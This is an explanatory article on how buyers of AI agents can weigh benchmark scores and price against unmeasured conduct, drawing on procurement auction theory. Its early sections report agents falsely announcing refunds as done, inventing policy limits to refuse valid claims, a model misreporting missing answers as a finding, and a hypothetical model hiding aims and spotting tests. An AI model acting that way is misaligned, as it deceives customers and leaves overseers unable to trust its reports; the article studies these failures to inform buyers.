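# How to weigh benchmark scores against unmeasured conduct when buying AI agents

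## What a buyer of AI agents can and cannot see

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. For example, it can read a customer's message, look up the order, issue a refund and write the reply. Companies and public bodies buy agents from suppliers, which either develop the underlying model themselves or resell someone else's. Buyers choose largely on price and benchmark scores, which measure how well an agent completes a set of tasks. These scores often leave out the agent's conduct, meaning its honesty, its respect for rules and agreements, and its treatment of customers and other outsiders. Economists who study procurement have long known a similar problem with human contractors, who can win with a low bid and then skimp on whatever the buyer cannot check.

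### Three suppliers for a refund desk

In this invented example, an online retailer wants an agent to handle refund requests, and suppliers A, B and C each offer one. The retailer gives every agent 1,000 tickets in a trial. It counts a ticket as resolved if the agent closes it without calling in staff and the customer does not write again within a week. It scores each agent by dividing the price per ticket by the share of tickets resolved. The retailer never sees the last two columns below, which count cases per 1,000 tickets.

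| Supplier | Price per ticket | Tickets resolved | Price per resolved ticket | False statements to customers | Valid refunds refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.46 | 92% | $0.50 | 30 | 25 |
| B | $0.44 | 80% | $0.55 | 15 | 10 |
| C | $0.51 | 85% | $0.60 | 4 | 3 |

A wins, and some of its lead comes from tickets like these. A customer returns a jacket, the payment system rejects the refund, and A's agent writes that the money is on its way. Card refunds are slow, so the customer waits more than a week before complaining, and the ticket counts as resolved. Another customer has a valid claim, but the agent rejects it by citing a 14-day limit that the retailer does not have. The customer gives up, and that ticket also counts as resolved. When the same refund fails for C's agent, it tells the customer that it cannot issue the refund and passes them to staff, which counts against C.

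Suppose that each false statement or wrongful refusal costs the retailer $5 in staff time and lost business, and that all of them are among the "resolved" tickets. A's 1,000 tickets then cost $460 plus 55 × $5, or $735, and A has properly resolved 920 − 55 = 865 of them, at 85 cents each. The same calculation gives 73 cents for B and 65 cents for C, which reverses the ranking. If each case cost the retailer less than about $1.15, A would still be the best buy, as it was under the retailer's crude formula.

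Real agents fail in these ways. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. In one, an airline agent announces a refund of $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of it. Claims of that kind closed 47% of the failed retail runs and 45% of the failed airline runs. Because tau2-bench checks the database, neither a false announcement nor an honest admission of failure earns anything, so two agents with the same score can fail in completely different ways. Outside the laboratory, the trade publication CX Foundation (2026) described a customer of the toilet-paper seller Who Gives a Crap who received an email saying a price would more than double, when the real rise was a few dollars. When the customer queried it, an AI agent confirmed the false figure.

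### A gap on the index and a tie in the work

A benchmark score can miss a lot even about the quality of an agent's work. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work. Graders marked the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the six models, including the two index leaders, met that standard.

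In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) measured the shortfall in an earlier round of the same exercise, in October. They scored each model by the share of rubric items its output satisfied. The rubric covered the points on which Epoch would judge a human employee's work. The highest average in that round was 65%, which they count as a failed task because a manager would reject the work or send it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was evaluating.

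According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra ranked above Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, but both averaged 65% on this work. The round had only eleven tasks, which may be too few to reveal a real difference between the two.

In Epoch's comparison, staff graded models' charts, analyses and draft articles. Those grades measure quality of work and are no evidence of a model's honesty or other conduct. The comparison still gives a buyer reason for caution. If a lead on an index need not carry over to professional work, which is close to what capability benchmarks try to measure, a buyer should not expect it to carry over to honesty toward customers.

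### Three ways conduct goes unmeasured

The retailer could miss the last two columns of its table because nobody records the conduct. It may keep only the closing status of each ticket and delete the conversations after a month. Or the agent may settle a dispute with a courier inside the courier's own system, leaving the retailer without a copy. Even a buyer who wants full records has little guidance. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. It lists as open questions what to log, in how much detail, and how to present the logs without overwhelming reviewers.

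The conduct is probably more often in the logs but not in the score. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the forerunner of tau2-bench, and then reviewed the conversations scored as successes. An agent that skipped an authorization, misstated the refund policy or made up a confirmation got the same credit as an agent that followed every step. Between 27% and 78% of the successes included some violation, and excluding those changed the ranking of the models.

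That range needs some care because the grader was a language model, GPT-5, which was also one of the three models tested, though Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand. Advani tried five language models as judges of whether an agent had finished its task. The best set-up reached only 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, because confident closing messages misled the judges. The exact share of tainted successes is therefore uncertain, but the benchmark certainly gives them full credit, since its rules for success do not cover the whole procedure.

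A buyer who tests an agent's conduct can still misjudge it, because the agent may behave differently in use. Much of this difference has ordinary causes. Tabassi and colleagues point out that agents vary from run to run and respond to their users and surroundings, so a good result in a contained trial does not guarantee dependable service. Competition makes the problem worse, since a developer can tune an agent to a known test without improving it anywhere else. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes a more worrying possibility, in which a model conceals aims that conflict with its users' until it is deployed. Such a model might detect that the retailer's test tickets are a test from their tidy spelling and invented order numbers. Tabassi and colleagues recommend controlled pilots and monitored trials with real users, and continued monitoring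 once the agent is in service.

### Unmeasured, unobservable, unverifiable

Unmeasured conduct is conduct that the buyer cares about but leaves out of the score that decides the award. The invented 14-day limit is an example, provided the retailer kept the conversation. Someone could have checked the transcript against the actual policy, but nobody did. The remedy is to read a sample of transcripts and count such errors.

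Conduct is unobservable if the buyer cannot see it even by looking, or could see it only at a prohibitive cost. If an agent refuses a claim because the receipt is missing, the transcript shows that reason but not whether training has tilted the agent toward outcomes that close tickets quickly, with the receipt as a pretext. How much other people can see may also affect how agents behave. In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently, Advani found false claims of completion in only 3% of failures, but cautions that one such domain cannot establish the cause.

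Unverifiable quality is quality that the buyer may see but cannot prove to a court or an arbitrator. The retailer's staff might read 200 conversations and agree that A's agent is grudging because it asks for the same photograph twice and leaves the customer's rights until last. A contract can require "fair treatment", but an arbitrator would struggle to say which conversations breached the clause. A false statement about a written policy is among the easiest kinds of conduct to verify. Air Canada's chatbot, as Fortune recalled, told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. A tribunal could compare the chatbot's statement with the airline's real policy, and Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, a law firm's note on the case, reports that the customer got a partial refund of C$650.88.

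The distinction matters because the retailer can't enforce a contractual ban on grudging service if nobody can prove a breach. Before it awards the contract, however, it doesn't need to convince a court, so it can have its own staff grade the 200 conversations and give points for what they find.

### Who the contractor is

In the economics of procurement, a contractor bids, wins the job and then decides how much care to take over it. With AI agents, the supplier bids and collects the money, but the agent does the work. The agent earns nothing from the contract and does not normally calculate, after the award, which corners to cut. The supplier may do so, but by then many of the decisions that shape the agent's conduct have already been made.

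Economists distinguish two gaps in what a buyer knows. A hidden type is a trait the other side already has before the deal. An award rule that favours suppliers with low hidden quality leads to adverse selection. A hidden action is something the other side does out of the buyer's sight, and it creates an incentive problem called moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) places hidden types before the parties interact and hidden actions during the interaction.

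That timing does not fit the sale of an AI agent very well. Months before the retailer asked for bids, A's developer decided which behaviour to reward in training and how much to spend on checking for honesty. Those choices were hidden actions, though the developer made them before any dealing with this retailer and for all its customers. By the day of the award, they have already shaped the agent's dispositions, so the retailer faces a hidden type. The retailer can use its formula only to choose among the agents on offer, not to make them more honest. If many buyers use the same formula, however, developers have reason to train their next models with it in mind.

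Both gaps reopen after the retailer signs, because the supplier can install a new version of the model, add a filter, rewrite the standing instructions that precede every conversation, or send the retailer's tickets to a cheaper model. Each of these is a hidden action and can leave the retailer with an agent of a different type from the one it tested. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) notes that in much of the market, providers mainly decide how to price and deliver the service. In its analysis, a buyer who can afford an inspection that reveals which model did the work removes this moral hazard completely. In its code-generation experiments, the supplier also gained less from the buyer's ignorance as the buyer's set of tests grew.

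Unlike the sellers in the textbook model, a developer may not even know its own type. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, stress that current training methods leave an agent's goals and behaviour opaque. They compare designing training rewards to writing a contract. Neither can provide for every case, so nobody can be sure what the finished agent is pursuing. A's supplier might say in good faith that its agent is honest and be mistaken.

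Whether an agent itself can shirk is still disputed. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) mentions that an agent might do so because training instilled unethical behaviour, or to save on computation at the client's expense. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* goes further and counts a deployed model that withholds what it knows as a case of moral hazard. It is sensible for a buyer to treat the supplier as the contractor and the agent as the product, because the supplier sets the price, responds to lost contract awards and can owe damages. If the model had aims of its own, the product would be more dangerous, but the supplier would still be the party to the contract.

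### The argument against buying on scores

The case against awards that rest on price and benchmark scores has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Buyers value conduct that they do not score.
2. Good conduct costs the supplier money or benchmark points.
3. Scores, together with price, drive awards.
4. Therefore awards push conduct down.

The retailer satisfies the first premise if a false statement harms it at all. The third premise is a matter of degree. A buyer who also runs a long pilot and calls earlier customers puts less pressure on conduct than one who ranks agents by a single measure.

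Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. In the refund example, good conduct puts C at a disadvantage in both ways. C's agent loses points whenever it hands a customer to staff, and it uses more computing power if it checks the payment system before each closing message. But another developer's careful training might produce an agent that resolves more tickets and tells fewer falsehoods. Honesty would then not lower the agent's score, and a high score would be a good sign about conduct. Which case fits real agents is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of conduct.

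If the premises hold, contract awards can worsen agents' conduct in two ways. Under adverse selection, the retailer picks A, whose agent was already the least honest of the three before the trial. Effort diversion takes longer, as suppliers shift work from what buyers don't score to what they do. Having lost, C now has a reason to train its next agent to hand over fewer tickets, which may be easiest to achieve by letting it write that the refund is on its way.

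## Scoring rules when quality can be measured

Economists first worked out how to buy on price and quality together for an easier case than the refund desk. In that case the buyer can measure every quality it cares about and can hold the supplier to what it promised. The standard procedure is a scoring auction, which has four steps:

1. The buyer announces a scoring rule, the formula that turns price and measured quality into one number.
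2. Each supplier offers a price together with a level of each quality.
3. The offer with the highest score wins.
4. The contract binds the winner to deliver what it offered, or something with the same score.

American highway authorities buy roadworks this way, adding the contractor's price to a daily charge for delaying drivers, multiplied by the number of days the work needs. The lowest total wins. Asker and Cantillon's *Properties of scoring auctions* (2008) reports that by 2003, 38 states used this method on large projects where time was critical. Since March 2025, the World Bank has required scored non-price criteria in most international tenders under its standard documents, and buyers must publish the criteria and weights in advance, according to its *Evaluating Bids and Proposals* (2025). The fourth step takes work after the award, so the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's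 guidance, *Application of Rated Criteria* (2026), also covers how to turn scored promises into arrangements for managing the contract.

### Why the best rule gives quality less than its full value

Yeon-Koo Che's *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993) is the founding analysis. In Che's model, a buyer gains V(q) − p from a contract, where V(q) is the money value of quality q and p is the price. Suppliers differ in how much quality costs them, and each knows only its own cost. Che showed that the buyer usually does better by announcing a scoring rule that gives quality somewhat less credit than it is worth, instead of one that reflects the buyer's true values.

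For example, suppose the retailer requires an agent to answer 80% of messages within a minute and values each further percentage point at $10,000 a year. The retailer can easily check a supplier's promise against time stamps. Providing q extra points costs a low-cost supplier $500 × q² a year and a high-cost supplier $1,000 × q² a year.

Suppose the retailer credits each point with its full $10,000. Each supplier adds points until the next one would cost more than the credit, so the low-cost supplier offers ten and the high-cost supplier five. Competition does not change these levels, because each supplier has already chosen the quality at which credit exceeds cost by the most. A supplier that needs a higher score to win does best to cut its price. The highest score each can reach without losing money is $50,000 for the low-cost supplier and $25,000 for the high-cost supplier.

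In a second-score auction, the winner only has to match the best losing score. The low-cost supplier therefore charges $75,000 to deliver ten points, which it can do at a cost of $50,000. In a first-score auction, the winner must deliver the score it bid, so suppliers bid below their break-even scores and hope to keep the difference. Che proved that the two formats are worth the same to the buyer on average when the scoring rule reflects the buyer's true values. Asker and Cantillon extended the proof to rules that depart from those values.

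Now suppose the retailer credits each point with only $8,000. Its true value is still $10,000 a point, and the low-cost supplier still wins.

| Credit per point | Points delivered | Price | Supplier's cost | Supplier's profit | Value to retailer minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | $75,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| $8,000 | 8 | $48,000 | $32,000 | $16,000 | $32,000 |

The two missing points would have been worth $20,000 and cost $18,000, so the lower credit wastes $2,000. The retailer still comes out $7,000 ahead because the supplier's profit falls by $9,000. That profit comes from the winner's cost advantage over its rival, which grows with the quality the rule encourages. If both suppliers had the same costs, the winner would have no profit to reduce, and the lower credit would cost the retailer $1,000 or $2,000. If each supplier is equally likely to be either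 kind, the lower credit leaves the retailer $2,750 better off on average.

The retailer in the example gives response times less credit only to limit the supplier's profit. It can see and enforce those times, so the reduction has nothing to do with hidden conduct. A buyer who wants to give a benchmark less weight because it worries that the agent may be dishonest needs a different argument, which comes from the study of auctions with hidden quality.

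The lower credit works only if suppliers believe the buyer will stick to it. Once the bids are in, the retailer may prefer a higher-quality offer than the one its rule favours. Procurement law often ties a public buyer to the published rule. Asker and Cantillon suggest that a private buyer could sign a contract with the bidders beforehand and have an outside auditor check the award, or rely on its reputation if it buys often.

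### Many costs, one number

Che's suppliers differ in a single respect, the cost of quality. Real suppliers differ in several. One may have low overheads but find each improvement expensive, while another has a large fixed cost and improves its service cheaply. Asker and Cantillon showed that, for predicting the auction, all these differences reduce to one number, which they call the supplier's pseudotype. It is the highest score the supplier could offer without making a loss:

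k = max over Q of [φ(Q) − c(Q)]

Here Q is the list of qualities, φ(Q) is the credit the scoring rule gives them, and c(Q) is what they cost this supplier. If the winner must deliver a score of t, its profit is k − t, whatever mix of costs produced k. Two suppliers with the same pseudotype k therefore face the same choice of how high to bid, though they may deliver quite different levels of quality.

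If the low-cost supplier from the example had an additional fixed cost of $25,000, its pseudotype at a credit of $10,000 a point would fall from $50,000 to $25,000. That would equal its rival's, although it would deliver ten points and the rival five. At a credit of $8,000, its pseudotype would be $7,000 and the rival's would be $16,000. So by changing the credit, the retailer can change which supplier is the stronger bidder as well as how much quality the winner delivers.

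The reduction to one number works only if the scoring rule subtracts price in money and suppliers' costs are independent, meaning that a supplier can't infer anything about its rivals' costs from its own. Resellers of the same underlying model might well have correlated costs. Branco's *The design of multidimensional auctions* (1997) analysed one case of correlated costs and found that, to get the best outcome in that case, the buyer must first select a supplier by auction and then bargain with it over the level of quality.

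Che's model and Asker and Cantillon's also assume that suppliers adjust quality to suit the scoring rule. This fits AI agents badly, because a developer has usually finished training its agent before any particular buyer asks for bids. Albano, Cipollone and colleagues, in *Scoring Rules in Experimental Procurement*, tested the case of fixed quality, which they compare to the sale of hospital scanners designed for a world market. They assigned each of 90 students a quality level in every round, and the students competed in groups of five by offering discounts. The bidder with the highest pseudotype won 95% of the auctions when quality carried two thirds of the weight, but only 43% when the discount did.

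The price-heavy rule brought the pseudotypes closer together, so a small misjudgment in bidding could change who won the contract. Under that rule, the strongest supplier was about a third of the way up the quality scale. The result suggests that the pseudotype predicts the winner less reliably when bidders are closely matched. It does not establish that buyers should favour quality, because Albano and colleagues defined the strongest bidder by the rule they were testing.

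### Thresholds, secret weights and bargaining

Asker and Cantillon proved that a scoring auction based on the buyer's true values always serves the buyer better than setting minimum standards and taking the cheapest bid that meets them. When the buyer chooses among qualifying bids on price alone, no supplier has a reason to exceed the minimum, and no single minimum suits every supplier.

Suppose the retailer demands ten extra points and pays the winner the lowest losing price. If it faces one supplier of each kind, it pays the high-cost supplier's cost of $100,000. The ten points are worth $100,000 to it, so it gains nothing. With a minimum of five points, it gains $25,000, the same as in the scoring auction. But if both bidders have low costs, it gains only $37,500 with the five-point minimum, compared with $50,000 in the scoring auction.

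The proof concerns thresholds that replace a score, so it doesn't count against using both. Under the World Bank guidance, for example, buyers check bids against the minimum technical requirements before they score the ones that remain.

Many buyers announce that quality matters but don't disclose the weights. Asker and Cantillon call this a beauty contest if each supplier makes a single offer, and a menu auction if each submits a schedule of prices for different levels of quality. In a beauty contest, suppliers have to guess what the buyer wants. With sealed bids and a second-price rule, they sometimes guess wrong, and the buyer is worse off than with a scoring auction. In an open auction with many rounds, suppliers can find the right offer by trial and error, and the buyer's disadvantage disappears as bid increments become very small.

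Menu auctions do as well as scoring auctions in both of those formats if suppliers can prepare all the offers at no cost. Under a first-price rule, where the winner receives the price it asked, neither auction always does better. In a version with two kinds of buyer, the kind that cares more about quality does at least as well with the menu auction, and the other does at least as well with the scoring auction.

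*Procurement when price and quality matter* (Asker and Cantillon, 2010) works out the best possible procedure for buying from suppliers with high or low fixed costs and a high or low cost of quality. That procedure is too intricate for practical use, since it depends on the exact mix of costs and even on the number of bidders, so the paper uses it to measure how far simpler procedures, including scoring auctions, fall short. If a plain auction based on the buyer's true values is worth 10 to the buyer and the ideal procedure is worth 12, a procedure worth 11 captures half of the possible gain.

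By this measure, the best scoring auction captured more than two thirds of the possible gain on average. Across 19 simulated markets with two suppliers, the averages ranged from 60% to 98%. The auction did worst where suppliers with low fixed costs tended to have a high cost of quality, and for some cost differences the share fell to 13%. These figures overstate what a real buyer would achieve, because buyers rarely know enough about suppliers' costs to find the best rule. Asker and Cantillon therefore also tested a crude rule that credits quality at 95% of its true value. It captured about 60% of the gain in the cases where it changed who won. They also found no systematic bias against quality in the ideal procedure when suppliers have two kinds of cost, which qualifies Che's advice.

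Bargaining did much worse. Asker and Cantillon modelled a buyer who negotiates with one supplier at a time and cannot return to a supplier after talks break down. In 18 of the 19 markets, this was worse on average than even the plain auction, so even a little direct competition between suppliers was worth more than the freedom to tailor the contract. The exception was a market where suppliers with low fixed costs usually had a low cost of quality too. When the buyer could return once to an earlier supplier, bargaining did far better, though still worse on average than the best scoring auction.

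### Money terms and ratio points

All these results concern rules in money terms, in which the buyer gives quality a dollar value and subtracts the price. Many procurement offices award points instead. A standard formula, which the Asian Development Bank (ADB, 2025) teaches to its borrowers' staff, gives the lowest bid full marks for price and every other bid a share:

price points = lowest price ÷ bid price × weight of price

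Each supplier's points for price then depend on another supplier's bid. In the following invented tender, price and quality carry 50 points each. Graders mark quality out of 100, so one mark is worth half a point. Supplier F may or may not enter.

| Supplier | Price | Quality mark | Quality points | Total without F | Total with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $100,000 | 60 | 30 | 50 + 30 = **80** | 25 + 30 = 55 |
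| E | $125,000 | 78 | 39 | 40 + 39 = 79 | 20 + 39 = **59** |
| F | $50,000 | 12 | 6 | – | 50 + 6 = 56 |

Without F, supplier D beats E by one point. F's cheap, poor-quality bid loses, but it makes E the winner instead of D, even though neither has changed its bid. F's bid halves the lowest price, which shrinks D's lead on price from ten points to five, while E's lead on quality stays at nine.

A rule that puts a dollar value on each quality mark cannot produce this reversal. If the retailer values a mark at $1,300, D beats E by $1,600 whether or not F bids. The retailer has to choose that value itself, whereas under the ratio formula the lowest bid in effect sets it. One extra mark offsets about $1,560 of E's price when F doesn't bid and about $3,130 when F does.

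Monckton Chambers, a London set of barristers, works through a similar reversal in *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015) and notes that the displaced bidder might attack the newcomer's price as abnormally low. In *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders* (2022), Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues added fictional losing bids to 303 Dutch public tenders to see how easily reversals could happen in practice. In tenders without a quality threshold, the winner changed in about one case in five. Under a curved relative formula, removing a real losing bid changed the winner in about one case in 40.

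The larger figure measures how fragile the awards were, since nobody had submitted the extra bids. But fragility matters if suppliers can exploit it. Schotanus and colleagues point out that bidders under such rules have to guess the lowest price and may rig the tender, for instance by having a friendly firm enter a bid meant to lose. Portugal bans relative scoring in public procurement, while South Africa requires it for price when several criteria decide the award. Stilger, Siderius and van Raaij (2017) compared 38 formulas in *A comparative study of formulas for choosing the economically most advantageous tender* and found that the choice of formula critically affects which bid wins.

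The theory also doesn't cover ratio points. Because the formula divides by price, the quality a supplier wants to offer can depend on how high a score it needs, and a single pseudotype no longer summarises its costs. A buyer of AI agents has the same problem if it awards benchmark points in proportion to the best score among the bidders. A top-scoring agent that is far too expensive to win would shrink the gap in quality points between the other agents and favour the cheaper one.

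### When a quality is missing from the contract

The results for scoring auctions also require the bid to cover every quality the buyer values and the contract to enforce each one. Asker and Cantillon call this "an essential assumption for all our results". The assumption holds for an agent's response time but often fails for its honesty.

Suppose a supplier saves $8,000 a year by letting its agent announce refunds without first checking the payment system. The saving raises its pseudotype by $8,000, just as a real gain in efficiency would. The supplier that can offer the highest score still wins, but it may not be the one that creates the most value for the retailer.

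Che's recommended credit also loses its justification, because it balances the supplier's profit against measured quality and does not account for how changing the weight affects conduct. The retailer cannot rely on the proofs that scoring beats thresholds, beauty contests and menu auctions either, since they count only the qualities in the contract. The simulated advantage of scoring over bargaining is equally unsafe, and Asker and Cantillon themselves suggest unenforceable quality as one possible reason why procurement managers still bargain. The reversal under ratio points still happens, because it is a matter of arithmetic and does not depend on whether the contract is complete.

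## Adverse selection: when the best bid signals a hidden weakness

The supplier that skipped payment checks saved $8,000, so its worse conduct let it make a better bid. If low costs often come from savings of that kind, a low bid is evidence of poor quality, and a buyer who takes the best bid tends to pick the suppliers it would most like to avoid. Economists have studied this form of adverse selection mainly in auctions on price alone, where the contract can't enforce quality. Their work gives buyers another reason to give a benchmark less weight, besides limiting the supplier's profit.

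### When a fixed offer beats an auction

Suppose the retailer wants a year of refund service and can buy it from two kinds of supplier. A careful supplier spends $80,000 and provides a service worth $130,000 to the retailer. A careless one spends $50,000 and provides a service worth $60,000. Two suppliers bid, each equally likely to be either kind, and the retailer cannot tell which kind either one is. It holds a second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, so each supplier bids its cost.

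| Bidders | Chance | Winner | Price | Retailer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careless | 1/4 | Careless | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| One of each | 1/2 | Careless | $80,000 | −$20,000 |
| Both careful | 1/4 | Careful | $80,000 | $50,000 |

The retailer gains $5,000 on average. If it refuses to pay more than $50,000, only careless suppliers bid, and its average gain rises to $7,500. It could do better by picking one supplier at random and making a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $80,000, which both kinds would accept. The retailer would gain $50,000 half the time and lose $20,000 the other half, for an average gain of $15,000.

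Manelli and Vincent (1995), in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, worked out when different procurement methods are best for a buyer whose suppliers privately know their own quality. They found that auctions are frequently inefficient. Often the buyer does best to make each supplier a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn, stopping when one accepts. The order of the offers does not depend on price, so a careless supplier cannot get an earlier offer by bidding low.

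The retailer would prefer to favour the higher bid, since it probably comes from a careful supplier, but careless suppliers would then bid high too. They can copy any careful supplier's bid and, because their costs are lower, earn more from winning at the same price. As Zhang (2026) explains in *Optimal Procurement Design*, under any workable rule a supplier with lower costs must have at least as good a chance of winning as one with higher costs. When the buyer would like to reverse that order, the best it can do is give both the same chance.

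Whether to do so depends on how fast quality rises with cost. Let v(c) be the value to the buyer of a supplier with cost c. The buyer's net benefit from choosing that supplier is

g(c) = v(c) − c − F(c)/f(c)

where F(c) is the share of suppliers with costs below c and f(c) is the density of suppliers at c. The last term accounts for the extra profit that cheaper suppliers can demand because they could pass themselves off as this one. If g falls as cost rises, an ordinary auction is best. If g rises throughout, the buyer should choose at random. When costs are spread evenly over a range, the dividing line is simple: the auction is best if each extra dollar of cost brings less than $2 of extra value, and the random choice is best if it brings more. A buyer may therefore do well to take the lowest bid even though it knows that cheaper suppliers are somewhat worse.

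### The lowball lottery auction

Between those extremes, quality may rise steeply with cost among the cheapest suppliers and slowly among the rest. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, designed the lowball lottery auction for this case. The buyer announces a floor price and a reserve price, the most it will pay. Suppliers submit sealed bids and the lowest wins, but bidding below the floor gives no advantage. If two or more bids are at the floor, the buyer picks the winner at random and pays the floor price. Otherwise the winner receives the second-lowest bid, or the reserve price if no other supplier bid at or below it.

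Formally, the rules forbid bids below the floor, so a supplier with lower costs bids the floor itself. The buyer gets the same result by accepting lower bids and treating them as bids at the floor. With a floor of 70 and a reserve of 100, the auction works like this:

| Bids | Winner | Price | Price without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 65, 90 | Draw between the first two | 70 | 65 |
| 60, 80, 90 | First | 80 | 80 |
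| 80, 85, 90 | First | 85 | 85 |
| 60, 105, 110 | First | 100 | 100 |

The floor changes the result only when at least two suppliers would bid below it. Even then, the buyer doesn't reject any of them, whereas the common practice of throwing out abnormally low bids removes cheap suppliers altogether.

Lopomo and colleagues proved that each supplier does best to bid its true cost, whatever the others bid. A supplier's own bid affects whether it wins but never raises its payment. If a supplier with a cost of 80 bids 75 instead of 80, the result changes only when the lowest rival bid is between 75 and 80, and the supplier then wins a contract that loses money. If it bids 85, the result changes only when the lowest rival bid is between 80 and 85, and it then misses a profitable contract.

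A supplier with a cost of 60 can't gain by exaggerating either. If it bids 75 against a rival at the floor, it gives up an even chance of a profit of 10. If the rival bids 72, it gives up a certain profit of 12. Bidding 50 wouldn't avoid the draw, because that bid would also count as 70. Suppliers therefore don't need to guess their rivals' bids. The buyer could get the same result on average by paying the winner its own bid, but it would need a different minimum bid that depended on the number of bidders.

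A higher floor makes the buyer pay more but lowers its chance of getting the cheapest and worst supplier. In Lopomo and colleagues' main example, two suppliers have costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a supplier with cost c is worth v(c) = 4c − 2c² to the buyer. If one unit is $100,000, a supplier with a cost of $25,000 is worth $87,500, and one with a cost of $50,000 is worth $150,000. The net benefit is g(c) = 2c − 2c², which rises until c is one half and then falls.

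Raising the floor from p brings suppliers with costs just above p into the draw. This pays as long as their net benefit, g(p), is at least the average for the suppliers already in it. That average is p − ⅔p², so the best floor solves

2p − 2p² = p − ⅔p²

which gives p = ¾, or $75,000. With that floor, the buyer gains about $36,800 on average, compared with $33,300 from either an ordinary auction or a pure lottery.

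The floor matters more when many suppliers bid. In an ordinary auction with ten bidders, the winner nearly always comes from the bottom of the cost range, and the buyer's average gain in this example drops to about $15,200. With the $75,000 floor, adding bidders instead raises the average gain slightly, to about $37,500. Lopomo and colleagues proved in general that the best floor does not depend on the number of bidders and that, with that floor, more bidders help the buyer.

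In this model, the floor affects only who wins, because paying a supplier more doesn't make it work better. Lopomo and colleagues give an example in which low cost still goes with low quality even when suppliers face fines. One supplier saves nothing by cutting effort, so it makes a full effort at a cost of 1. Another saves a lot by cutting effort, so it makes half the effort. Its total cost is 0.75, including an expected fine of 0.25, so it can underbid the better supplier.

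Lotteries also have drawbacks. Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky (2025), in *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?*, support using them more widely but describe the evidence so far as modest. They note that lotteries leave suppliers with higher profits, which may be politically awkward, and that the basic models assume bidders do not collude. A buyer who doesn't know enough about costs to set a floor could use a third-price lottery, in which the two lowest bidders enter a draw and the winner is paid the third-lowest bid.

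### What the Italian auctions can show

Lopomo and colleagues applied their method to public works in Italy, comparing the government's first-price auctions with the lowball lottery it could have held. They took the distribution of suppliers' costs from *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions* (2018), where Decarolis estimated it from bids. Two other data sets recorded how late the winning firms finished and how far the final payment exceeded the winning bid.

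The data didn't show how closely delays and overruns were tied to a supplier's cost, so Lopomo and colleagues tried every strength of that link from 0, where they are unrelated, to 1, where cost alone determines them and the cheapest supplier is always the worst. The best lowball lottery raised the government's surplus (the value of the work minus its price) by 15% at full strength and by about 2.5% at half strength. When the link was weak, the best floor was so low that the auction became an ordinary one. Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You’re Concerned about Quality* (2024) describes the savings as a few percentage points and says the government pays somewhat more at first but recovers the extra through fewer delays and overruns.

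The 15% is therefore a high-end figure, not an estimate of what Italy lost. Lopomo and colleagues also assumed seven bidders, the average in the data, and that each percentage point of delay or overrun cost the government €2,000. They set the base value of a finished project high enough that the government would always want to buy. A higher base value would reduce the percentage gain, because the same saving would be a smaller share of the surplus. They call their assumptions stark and did not run the robustness checks that a policy recommendation would need.

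Separate evidence supports the link. Some Italian authorities used average-bid auctions, in which the bid closest to the average wins. Firms submitted nearly identical bids, so the winner was chosen almost at random. According to Lopomo and colleagues, Decarolis found that delays and overruns tended to be lower in these auctions than under first-price rules. Average-bid auctions are still a poor substitute for a floor price. Decarolis found them typically less efficient than first-price auctions, and if every firm bids the same high price, none gains by changing its bid.

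### When the trouble is not at the bottom

A floor price is the right remedy if quality concerns are worst among the cheapest suppliers. Zhang considered buyers whose concerns may be worst at other cost levels. In Zhang's bid-restricted auction, suppliers may bid only within certain intervals. Suppliers whose costs fall in the same gap between intervals all bid the lowest amount allowed above that gap, so they tie and have the same chance of winning.

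The buyer's choice of which bids to allow generalizes the earlier results. Allowing every bid up to the reserve price gives an ordinary auction, allowing only one bid gives a lottery, and forbidding only bids below some price gives the lowball lottery auction.

In one of Zhang's examples, two suppliers sell a machine, and more reliable versions cost more to make. The buyer's benefit from extra reliability rises steeply near the top of the range, because a machine that rarely fails keeps earning for a long time. If costs run from $0 to $100,000, the buyer should allow only bids up to $34,600 or a bid of exactly $100,000. Zhang calculated that this rule is worth at least 8.3% more to the buyer than an ordinary auction or a lottery. The best lowball lottery auction here has no effective floor, so it is no better than an ordinary auction.

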